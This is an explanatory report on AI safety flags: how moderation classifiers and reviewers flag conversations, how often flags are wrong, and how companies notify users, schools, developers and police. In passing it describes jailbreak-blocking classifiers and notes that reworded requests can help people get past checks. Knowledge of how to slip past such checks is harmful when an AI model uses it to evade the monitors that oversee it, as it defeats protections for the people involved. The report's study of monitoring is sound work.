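# Who should be told when an AI interaction is flagged by a safety system

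## What a safety flag is and who could be told about it

Companies that offer AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude check much of what users write and much of what the systems write back, mostly automatically. A safety flag is the mark that a check puts on a message, conversation or account that may be dangerous or against the company's rules. A threat against a classmate can trigger a flag, and so can the ordinary work of a novelist or security researcher.

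A safety flag does not notify anyone by itself, so someone at the AI company, or at another company that built a product on its model, has to decide whether to tell the user, and whether to tell a parent, a school, the police or a regulator. Companies decide differently, partly because they hold different information and partly because telling someone can serve different purposes.

### One message in a tutoring application

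A fourteen-year-old is writing a short story for English class about a heroine who wants revenge on a teacher. The pupil asks the school's AI tutor which cleaning product the heroine could slip into the teacher's coffee unnoticed. This example is hypothetical, but the systems in it are real. Most of them belong to OpenAI, whose models outside developers build into their own products. The school's part of the example is based on *How are administrators alerted to moderated Khanmigo chats?*, a guide from the education non-profit Khan Academy to its AI tutor, which uses OpenAI's moderation tool to identify the most serious cases.

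Before any person reads a message, a classifier, which is a model that sorts content into categories of risk, scores it. The classifier OpenAI offers to developers returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including violence, self-harm and illicit activity, plus a single true-or-false field named "flagged". Each number expresses confidence that the text belongs in the category, not how dangerous the text is, so a lurid passage from a war novel can score higher than a quiet but serious threat. Even an AI's refusal to help can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals and not as an automatic decision to block. Its own tests, reported in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), show much better results for sexual content than for threatening harassment.

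Suppose the story scores 0.86 for violence. Whether that triggers a flag depends on the threshold, the score at which the developer has chosen to react. TSPA, an association for people who work in trust and safety, describes a system that automatically removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a human reviewer. That system would send the story to a reviewer, but if the lower threshold were 0.9, the same text would not be flagged.

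The model provider, the company that runs the underlying model, makes its own check in addition to the developer's. Each check has its own threshold, so one sentence can be flagged twice. OpenAI, for example, sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, with particular attention to biology and chemistry, and a question about poisoning coffee could plausibly be flagged there too. OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and if those fail, the pupil receives no text.

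Other flags are based on a pattern across several messages. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes a system for the OpenAI models that the company sells through its Azure cloud. The system looks at how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether repeated attempts to get around the safeguards suggest intent.

People or automated tools may then review the flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They may find a violation or signs that the user could carry out an act of violence, pass the case on for closer study, or dismiss it. A reviewer who saw the English assignment a few lines above the coffee question would probably dismiss that flag. Microsoft by default uses automated tools, including other AI models,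 for the first review, and staff step in when those tools are not confident enough or not available. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to have no human review.

The last step is to decide what to do about the flag, if anything. The system may refuse to answer, block the answer, or use a fallback, in which a different and usually less capable model takes over the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a subtler option. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. Companies can also warn, suspend or ban users. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, detection in ChatGPT typically leads to a warning or a blocked response,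 and only rarely to a ban.

OpenAI has a separate set of escalating penalties for developers. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

### Suspicion and decision

A flag is a suspicion, and it differs from a moderation decision, in which the company takes an action such as withholding an answer, sending a warning or closing an account. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice that an extra check is running does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

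Duties to tell people usually attach to the action taken on a flag, not to the flag itself. This is reasonable because an action disadvantages someone, who then has something to contest, and it has a date and a stated ground. A flag means that a score crossed a threshold, and both the score and the threshold can change. OpenAI, for example, warns developers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the classifier. A duty to announce every flag would also oblige companies to tell people about suspicions that a reviewer quickly dropped. OpenAI's notices to account holders are likewise tied to actions, with a separate notice and appeal link for warnings, temporary suspensions and closures.

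The distinction between a flag and enforcement is not always clear. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may limit access to a model while it is still reviewing the activity, so a user can face restrictions on suspicion alone. Steering is also hard to classify because it changes what the user gets, but the user may notice only a less useful answer. If a policy promises notice of "enforcement" without defining the word, it is unclear whether users would be told in either case.

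By contrast, the flag itself triggers alerts to schools. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, the system automatically sends the responsible adult an email and an in-platform notification when it flags a chat. The teacher receives the alert before anyone has assessed the chat, and so is in effect its reviewer.

### What each party sees if nobody tells it anything

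The pupil, who is the end user, sees a slow answer, a refusal, an error or an ordinary reply. OpenAI advises developers to show a loading spinner during the delay, so a safety check can look like a bad connection.

The developer of the tutor knows far more. It has the pupil's account, the class, the assignment and the whole chat, along with the results of any moderation check it requested. But it sees mainly the effects of the provider's separate checks, such as an error code or an email to the organisation's address.

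The provider has the text and its own classifiers, but it may not know that the writer is fourteen or at school. The safety identifier, a code that marks which end user a request came from without naming that person, connects the provider's information to the developer's. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that developers hash a username or email address, turning it into a string that does not reveal the original, and send the result with each request. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the developer. Without a code for each user, the provider may be unable to tell one curious pupil from the rest of the school, so OpenAI's cybersecurity rules allow it to suspend the whole organisation.

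Other companies may sit between the developer and the provider, such as a gateway that routes the developer's requests to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that forwards the opaque code to whichever provider answers, so that the provider can act against one abusive user rather than all of the developer's traffic.

Who sees a flagged interaction can also depend on the cloud host, a company that rents out other companies' models on its own servers. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, with an exemption for some customers, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. AWS does not share the retained text with Anthropic. Google Cloud also keeps prompts and responses for the same model for up to 30 days, but it requires customers to agree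 to share the data with Anthropic. The pupil's question could therefore reach Anthropic's abuse monitoring through Google Cloud but not through AWS, and neither the pupil nor the teacher could tell the difference.

When a pupil's chat is flagged, who Khan Academy alerts depends on who set up the pupil's access. If a parent did, the parent gets the alert. If the school did, the alert goes to the teacher who set the assignment or, outside an assignment, to the primary teachers of the pupil's classes. A parent connected to a school account gets no alert but can find the flagged chat in the child's history. School administrators can receive the most serious alerts, but only if someone has added them to a list that is empty by default. Teachers' alerts look the same whatever the severity, so a teacher who has dismissed twenty emails about swearing gets no visual cue if the next one is more serious.

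Police and regulators learn about an individual flag only if someone tells them or they ask. OpenAI states that most of its enforcement stays between the company and the user, and that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues point out in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) that outsiders, including researchers, have no access to chatbot companies' moderation decisions and have to infer them by sending prompts and examining the responses.

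### Why tell anyone

One reason to tell someone about a flag is fairness to the person judged. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of how AI models help to detect abuse online, ties the legitimacy of moderation to procedural justice, meaning that users can understand decisions and contest them. On this view, the company should explain what it did and why to whoever bears the consequence. That is the pupil if the tutor blocks the pupil's account, and the developer if the provider threatens to cut off the whole application.

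Prevention requires someone who can act in time. For the coffee question, that is most likely the English teacher, who can ask about the story. If the plan were real, a counsellor or the police might be the right people. MagicSchool's *Student moderations*, the guide to another education product's alerts, separates "urgent" alerts about possible serious harm, which call for a counsellor or an administrator, from "flagged" ones, which can wait until a teacher has time. These recipients need the student's name and the text of the message quickly, and have little use for an account of which rule it broke.

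The third aim is oversight of the flagging system itself. A regulator or an outside researcher wants to know how many messages the system flags, how often reviewers overrule it, and whether it treats some groups differently. Even thorough notices to individual users don't provide this information, because each user sees only one case. Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini on election questions in ten languages and found major inconsistencies in moderation between languages, which a user writing in only one language would have had little chance of noticing.

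*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports that the experts who took part wanted moderation to be accountable to both users and the broader public. One remarked that efforts to make moderation work better are often unrelated to efforts to change how people perceive it. Sometimes these aims conflict. If the pupil really means to poison the teacher, a prompt and full explanation to the pupil is fair, but it may also lead the pupil to continue planning where nobody is watching. Alerting the teacher could prevent the poisoning, but if the pupil was only writing a story, the alert would make the teacher suspicious before the pupil could respond. A regulator checking the system may not need the pupil's name or the text.

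A warning email from the provider to the developer has to serve two of the aims at once. The developer is being judged, since it can lose access, and it is often the only party that can match a hashed code to a real pupil and step in.

### Forms of disclosure

Companies can inform people about their safety measures without notifying anyone of a particular flag, usually by publishing the rules in advance. Anthropic states in its usage policy that it may warn users or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access if it suspects a violation. Users can't learn from this policy whether a classifier has flagged their own conversations. Published rules also show little about what companies do in practice. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) raised the possibility that some firms published such policies mainly for public relations, since a policy costs nothing if the firm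 never invests in enforcing it.

Notice at the time reaches the user during the conversation, as OpenAI's message about an additional check does. It lets the pupil rephrase the question or explain that it is for a story. But the company knows least at this point, and often no person has looked at the conversation yet.

With delayed notice, the provider waits until it has reached a firmer judgement. Microsoft emails the customer once its review has confirmed a certain level of abuse, and except in severe or recurring cases the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. The customer here is the developer, who decides whether to tell the pupil. Even direct users are not always promised notice. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI writes that it "may" notify people of enforcement action, with details and reasons.

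Published totals help with oversight, but individuals can't learn about their own cases from them. The February 2025 version of Anthropic's *Platform Security* listed 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, about 36,000 appeals and about 1,500 successful appeals. About 4 percent of appeals succeeded, but that is not the rate of wrongful bans, because only about one in thirty bans was appealed.

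Assessments of the companies have shifted toward this form too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on what they disclose. Earlier editions included questions on whether companies justify enforcement to users and allow appeals. The 2025 edition replaced those with others, including one on whether a company publishes enforcement statistics. That is a fair test of oversight, but a company could pass it without explaining any decision to the person affected. Such statistics also tend to count actions. A tally of bans, for example, leaves out refusals, steered answers and flags that a reviewer dismissed, and the pupil's coffee question would most likely have ended as one of those.

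## How often flags are wrong, and how sure to be before telling anyone

A safety classifier can make very few mistakes and still be wrong about most of the conversations it flags when the danger is rare. Very few people who write something violent to a chatbot are about to hurt anyone. A notification policy therefore has to be based on the share of flags that are right, which can be far lower than the classifier's accuracy.

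### A worked example

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations and 100 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are dangerous, meaning that the user really intends to harm someone. The classifier catches 95 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and they are optimistic about the classifier's accuracy.

The classifier correctly flags 95 conversations. It also flags 0.1 percent of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000 false positives. Of the roughly 10,095 flags, 0.94 percent are correct.

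Now suppose people read every flagged conversation and pass on 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones. They would pass on about 86 true flags and 100 false ones, so about 46 percent of the flags they pass on would be correct.

| Stage | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.94% |
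| After human review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Working with odds gives the same result more quickly. The odds that a conversation is dangerous start at about 1 to 100,000. Each check multiplies them by the rate at which it passes true cases, divided by the rate at which it passes false ones. For the classifier that is 95 percent over 0.1 percent, or 950, and for the reviewers it is 90 percent over 1 percent, or 90. The final odds are about 85,500 to 100,000, which is a probability of 46 percent.

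Writing the calculation this way makes it easier to see which improvements matter. Raising the classifier's catch rate from 95 to 100 percent barely changes the result, while halving its false positives doubles the odds that a flag is right. The reviewers matter just as much. If they passed on 10 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent, only about 8 percent of the flags they passed on would be right.

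The classifier also misses 5 of the 100 dangerous conversations, and the reviewers dismiss another 9 or 10. As a result, nobody is told about roughly one in seven.

### How sure is sure enough

Whether 46 percent is enough depends on what happens next. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, B the benefit of telling someone if it is, and C the harm of telling them if it isn't. Telling brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

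pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C).

The confidence needed before telling anyone depends only on the ratio of the harm of a mistake to the benefit of telling. It is 10 percent if the benefit is nine times the harm and 50 percent if the two are equal.

A message asking the user what they meant, or offering a helpline, does little harm if the flag is wrong, so a 10 percent chance that the flag is right may be enough to send one. A police visit to the home of someone who was writing a short story does much more harm. If that harm is as large as the expected benefit of a justified visit, the flag in the example is reliable enough for the provider to send the message but not to call the police.

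When a life may be at stake, B is the value of that life multiplied by the chance that telling this recipient saves it, minus whatever a milder step would have achieved. Counting the full value of the life would set the bar too low. If that made B a thousand times C, the bar would fall to about 0.1 percent and the provider should report all 10,095 flags without reviewing any. C also rises with the number of mistaken reports, because officers who receive 10,000 mistaken tips have less time for the 95 real ones. These corrections raise the bar but don't produce an agreed number, so people who accept the formula can still disagree about where to set a police threshold.

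The formula also adds up benefits and harms that fall on different people. The benefit, B, goes to a potential victim, while most of the harm, C, falls on the person wrongly reported. Someone who finds that unfair could set a minimum p for the harshest measures, including account bans, however large B is.

The classifier's score measures whether a text fits a category, not the danger behind it, so it isn't simply p either. OpenAI's announcement *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* described the scores as calibrated probabilities that content violates a policy. If the calibration holds, the score might serve as a rough estimate of p for a notice that a text broke a content rule, but it can't for a warning that someone is in danger.

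### Measured error rates for suicide and violence

The most useful published figures come from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. An AI judge read each conversation four times, looking for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. To check the judge, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing which ones the judge had flagged.

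The clinicians found such content in 6 of the 600. Counting a conversation as flagged when at least three of the four readings agreed, the judge caught all 6 and correctly cleared 589 of the other 594, a specificity of 99.2 percent. But only 6 of its 11 flags were right, and with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, but the study used a blinded random sample, which is a better design than most research in this area has.

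The result also depends heavily on who uses Ash. One conversation in 100 contained suicidal or self-injury content. If 1 conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, as in the worked example, and the judge had the same false positive rate, only about one flag in 840 would be right. A flag counts as right here if the content was present, whether or not the user was about to act on it.

Flags look more accurate in laboratory tests, partly because crises make up so much of the test data. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter from Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them, on 1,800 simulated messages. Half described a crisis, such as suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. The Verily filter caught 99.0 percent of the crisis messages and cleared 99.2 percent of the rest. OpenAI's moderation model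 raised one false flag but missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages.

The researchers projected that if only 2 percent of messages described a crisis, about 72 percent of the Verily filter's flags would be correct, compared with about 90 percent of OpenAI's. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, however, the Verily filter cleared only 85.9 percent of the harmless ones. By the same arithmetic, only about one in eight of its flags would be correct at a 2 percent crisis rate. Nelson and colleagues concluded that even the best models would raise too many false alarms to run without human oversight.

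*Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of how to measure suicide risk, draws all its posts from crisis-oriented forums on Reddit. The paper warns that its figures can't be used to estimate how many alerts a deployed system would raise, or how many would be right, because most real traffic carries no risk signal.

Nearly a dozen US states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal expressions, and several demand "evidence-based methods". But Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no scalable, highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. In one test Hanson describes, the user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

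There is much less published evidence for violence. Some of it comes from the simulated messages about violence towards others in Nelson's test. As of early December 2026, none of the large providers appears to have published the share of its violence flags that turn out to be right in live conversations, before or after human review. Someone would need that number to judge a policy on calling the police.

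Companies could reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but they would then miss more real cases. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) measured this trade-off for a classifier trained to detect harmful text. When limited to flagging at most 1 percent of harmless text, the classifier caught 40 percent of the harmful text. When it reasoned step by step before answering, it caught only 13.8 percent at the same false-positive rate, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. The imaginary classifier above is much better than this, since it catches 95 percent at a tenth of that false-positive rate.

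### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* names the three categories in which false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates. The three are biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which here means attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The page's other category is cybersecurity. If a classifier stops a request before the model has written anything, the customer pays for it in those three categories but not in the others. Anthropic charges for these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Limiting the charge to its most reliable classifiers fits the decision rule, since a wrong flag there costs the customer money. But without the rates, a biologist whose work Claude keeps refusing can't tell whether this is a rare mistake.

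Anthropic has published refusal rates for a different system, which blocks jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the system refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. An earlier version refused 0.38 percent, which limited its use. These rates include correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of all traffic wrongly refused, not false-positive rates. In 10 million exchanges, the newer system would refuse about 5,000 and the older one about 38,000.

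OpenAI has published the most about images. In November 2026 it released a classifier for child sexual abuse material, which it trained and evaluated with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested the classifier on images users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48 percent fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right.

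That is a large improvement over the old tool, but it is not an error rate. In the worked example, a similar improvement would cut the number of flags from 10,095 to about 5,250 and raise the share that are right from 0.9 to 1.8 percent. If 40 percent of the old tool's flags were right, it would raise that share to nearly 80 percent.

Results from companies that tried the classifier early are more concrete, though they measure different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The other flags may also have been correct, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone whose image was correctly flagged.

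OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested. The non-profit ROOST, which makes free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the launch, calls it the first for a classifier of this kind. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card explains why the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic.

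The card also breaks down the misses by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier caught about 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. A single average would have hidden this gap. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether theirs do better.

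### What human review adds and where it fails

A reviewer can notice what a score leaves out, such as the English assignment a few lines above the question about coffee. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that developers of riskier products have people review high-confidence or high-severity signals, and that reviewers understand the limits of any automated system. In the worked example, review raises the share of correct flags from under 1 percent to 46 percent. But this assumes that reviewers pass on only 1 percent of false flags, and there are several reasons to doubt they would do so well.

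Reviewers may lack context. One Ash user invented a code that used shapes and symbols for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's safety classifier did not react, although the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources. A reviewer who saw only the later messages would not have understood them. A flag may also be accurate about the text but misleading about the user. Anthropic says its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a flag.

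Fiction is difficult for a related reason. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 AI models as judges of real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. Some labelled a harmless role-play, in which a man drags the user's character away, as physical aggression. One model had a false-positive rate of 90 percent. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which tested detectors of risky chatbot replies, found that an AI judge flagged 26.7 percent of Replika's replies for claiming to have a body. The paper suggests that the judge may have taken stage directions literally. People would rarely make that mistake, but they can't always tell a story from a real plan disguised as one.

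People also disagree about what a correct flag is. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier's false positives included prompts about lethal methods and covert poisoning that human labellers had marked as safe. It argues that flagging these was defensible and that the true error rate is lower than the benchmark shows. The developers have an interest in that conclusion, but the pupil's question about the coffee is the sort of prompt careful people would disagree about. Narrower questions are easier to agree on. The clinicians in the Ash audit agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a conversation contained suicidal or self-injury content.

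Volume limits review as well. At three minutes each, the 10,095 flags in the worked example would take about 500 hours to read, and a reviewer would dismiss around 105 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. The Ash audit ran into this problem with far fewer flags. In September 2025, Stamatis and colleagues sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings and that the app's own classifier had missed. Only 45 of these 276 conversations contained what the judge was meant to find. The clinicians couldn't keep up, so for the December sample they required flags in three of the four readings. This reduced the number of conversations to 68, of which 35 were correctly flagged.

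Finally, reviewers may defer to the machine. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) examined an AI model that searched UK police incident logs for signs that someone was vulnerable. The model found too many. Some of its errors were obvious, but others were plausible enough to pass a casual check, and the pattern became visible only when people reviewed a large, carefully chosen sample. The study did not measure deference, but it shows how a hurried reviewer could approve a wrong flag that looks reasonable. If such approvals raised the share of false flags passed on from 1 to 10 percent, the 46 percent in the worked example would fall to 8, below even the 10 percent bar.

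One remedy is to copy the Ash audit's random sample. A provider could mix some unflagged conversations into the review queue and hide from reviewers which ones the classifier flagged. Reviewers would then have to judge the text itself, and the provider would learn something about how many dangerous conversations its classifier misses.

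## Telling users at the moment a message is flagged

When a classifier flags a message, the user is usually still waiting for an answer, so the company has only seconds to decide what to show. As in the worked example, nearly everyone who saw a notice then would be innocent, so the company has to word it for them, knowing that a dangerous user will sometimes read it too.

### What a company can show

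The table lists the main options, using the pupil whose story involves a poisoned coffee.

| The company's response | What the pupil sees | What the pupil can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An ordinary answer, perhaps from a different model | Nothing, unless the answer seems unusually poor |
| Delay | A loading spinner | Very little, since a bad connection looks the same |
| Plain refusal | A sentence declining to help | That the request failed, but not why |
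| Refusal that names the safety system | A message that a safety check stopped the answer | That rewording or adding context might help |
| Fallback notice | An answer labelled with the name of a weaker model | How far to trust the answer, and whether to try again |
| Warning screen | A statement of the rule and the consequences, perhaps with a helpline | What the company suspects |
| Temporary suspension | No access for a set time | That the company takes the suspicion seriously |

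A company can easily defend not telling a user about a flag that changes nothing. If the company has changed the answer, though, the user may rely on something worse than what they asked for, which makes silence much harder to defend.

Users don't necessarily prefer the more open options, though. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the US played users with harmless or harmful motives and rated a chatbot's pre-generated replies. They rated flat refusals lowest, and refusals that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic somewhat higher. The best-rated way of withholding information was a deliberately vague reply that sounded cooperative and never mentioned a refusal. Compared with a full answer, it lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, even ratings for transparency.

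Zheng and colleagues recommend such replies, but their experiment wasn't designed to detect the main drawback, which is that someone who needs the missing detail may think the vague reply is all the model can provide. Participants rated each reply on the spot and never had to act on it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, to handle some cybersecurity requests similarly, by giving the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk parts. That seems a good compromise if the reply includes a notice that something was left out.

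### ChatGPT's routing of emotional conversations

In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. OpenAI was testing a safety router, which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could send a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better suited for those topics. The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

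According to The Decoder, OpenAI first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", and Turley's statement extended it to a much wider range of conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off or easily see when it happened, and one complained of "silent overrides".

Some of the anger was about losing control over the choice of model, and some was about secrecy. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who relied on the older GPT-4o for emotional support wrote that they could accept GPT-5 but had a right to know which model they were talking to. The user said the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after the switch. If so, the interface was showing the wrong model name, which is worse than showing no name at all.

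OpenAI had some reason to be discreet. Someone writing about a death in the family might read a notice from a safety system as a diagnosis, or as a sign that they had said something wrong, and stop writing. But a label can name the answering model without giving a reason. Naming the model only on request helps only users who already suspect a switch.

In the statement, Turley defended the routing and did not offer automatic notices. OpenAI's move towards such notices is better documented for its coding tools, where a second dispute began five months later.

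### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing notices

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which can read and edit a user's files. Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI stated in the model's system card, a public account of its tests and safeguards, that it would route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The practice was therefore public, but users had no reliable way to tell when their own requests were being rerouted.

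On 12 February 2026, one subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, saw that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the log on the forum Hacker News as *Ask HN* (2026). A bug apparently caused some cases of requests being rerouted to another model, by flagging users for cyber abuse who should never have been under suspicion. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a participant passed on what appears to be the company's response. OpenAI planned to add notifications throughout Codex to tell people about the rerouting, with a link to a programme where they could verify their identity and regain access.

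A programmer in this position may waste hours checking the prompt and the code for the cause of the agent's mistakes, because an unannounced change of model is a less obvious explanation. Silence also hurts the company, because users can't report a wrong flag they don't know about. Vaughan describes a user whom the classifier flagged in April 2026 during routine work on a user interface. OpenAI staff thanked the user for the report and said it would help them tune the classifier.

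OpenAI added a "model rerouted" notification to the Codex code. It gives the requested model, the model that answers instead, and the reason for the switch. When it was added, the code allowed only one reason, high-risk cyber activity, though the developers wrote that they might later use the notification for other purposes, such as managing capacity. The notification also identifies the turn in the conversation, so an application can attach it to the affected reply. By April, according to Vaughan, rerouted users saw a notice in the product.

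OpenAI also later gave users more say. When a request to certain GPT-5.6 models needed extra checks, the user could wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. In an earlier version of its help page, OpenAI promised that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", though this didn't cover other kinds of routing. The current, shorter version omits both the promise and the option of a faster model. The omission may not reflect a change in policy, but users can no longer tell from the page whether a silent switch is possible.

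### Current notices at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic tells users when a flagged message triggers an automatic fallback to another model. If a user asks Claude Opus 5.5 a virology question that its biology classifier flags, the older, weaker Opus 5 answers instead. The user sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that wrote the reply. The conversation then stays on Opus 5 until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the message first. Anthropic charges for the fallback reply at Opus 5's rates.

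Users can also turn automatic switching off. The conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and they can edit the message and retry, or send it unchanged to a less capable model. Which setting is better depends on the work. Someone who leaves Claude Code running overnight may prefer that a weaker model continue the task rather than have it pause until morning, while a toxicologist checking a dose may prefer no answer to a less reliable one. Automatic switching is on by default, which favours the overnight user, but the label on the reply gives the toxicologist a chance to notice that a less capable model wrote it.

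These arrangements apply in Anthropic's own products. Developers who build on Claude have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code and a field giving the reason the model stopped. An application that checks only for error codes could miss the block and show its user an empty or broken reply.

When a biology or cybersecurity request fails OpenAI's additional check, the user may see "This content can't be shown". OpenAI advises people with a permitted purpose to narrow the request, for example by asking how to fix a weakness and leaving out details of how to exploit it. This advice helps security engineers and, to a lesser extent, people trying to get past the check.

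The wording has become gentler. Some older versions of the products told users that their conversations had "multiple flags" for possible cybersecurity or biological risk. The newer message says the request needs additional safety checks, which describes what the system is doing and doesn't read like an entry on the user's record.

The notice can also fail to say whether the check applies to one message or the whole account. According to the earlier version of OpenAI's help page, many risky-looking requests in a short period could put the whole account under extra checks for a time. Every request to the affected models then went through those checks, including requests unrelated to biology or security, and activity in Codex could slow down answers in ChatGPT. A user who reads that "this request" needs a check would look for the problem in that request, even if earlier ones had caused it.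 A better notice would state which kind of check applies.

### Warning screens and 24-hour suspensions

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a firmer response to people who try to obtain sexual material involving children through ChatGPT, which already blocked such requests. According to Newsroom America, ChatGPT now interrupts the attempt with a warning about the consequences and information on where to find help. OpenAI also removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

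The screen shows the user that the company has noticed the attempt, which may deter another, and gives someone who wants to stop a way to do so. OpenAI drew on advice from specialists, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) adds that Joel Scanlan, a researcher at the University of Tasmania, independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. Neither outlet gives the results, and it is unclear whether the trial took place in ChatGPT.

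A mistaken warning of this kind does far more harm than a mistaken delay. The user loses access for a day and also loses the conversation, which may contain unrelated work and is the best evidence of what they asked. The accusation is also among the most serious a company can make. By the decision rule, OpenAI should therefore be much surer before showing this screen than before running an extra check. Neither report gives the confidence level required for the warning or says whether a person looks at the conversation first.

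The most painful error would be to show the warning to a victim who is describing abuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem aware that such conversations need separate handling, since they jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

### Whether notices change behaviour

Most of the evidence comes from other settings. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019) and found that when moderators explained why they had removed a post, its writer was less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for automated notices. But the study was observational, and moderators may have chosen to give explanations to the users who seemed most likely to listen.

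*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a controlled experiment on Twitter. When Twitter detected offensive language in a draft, it prompted some users to reconsider before posting. These users posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompt. Part of the drop came from revised or deleted drafts, but prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets afterwards. The effect is small, but showing a prompt takes almost no resources.

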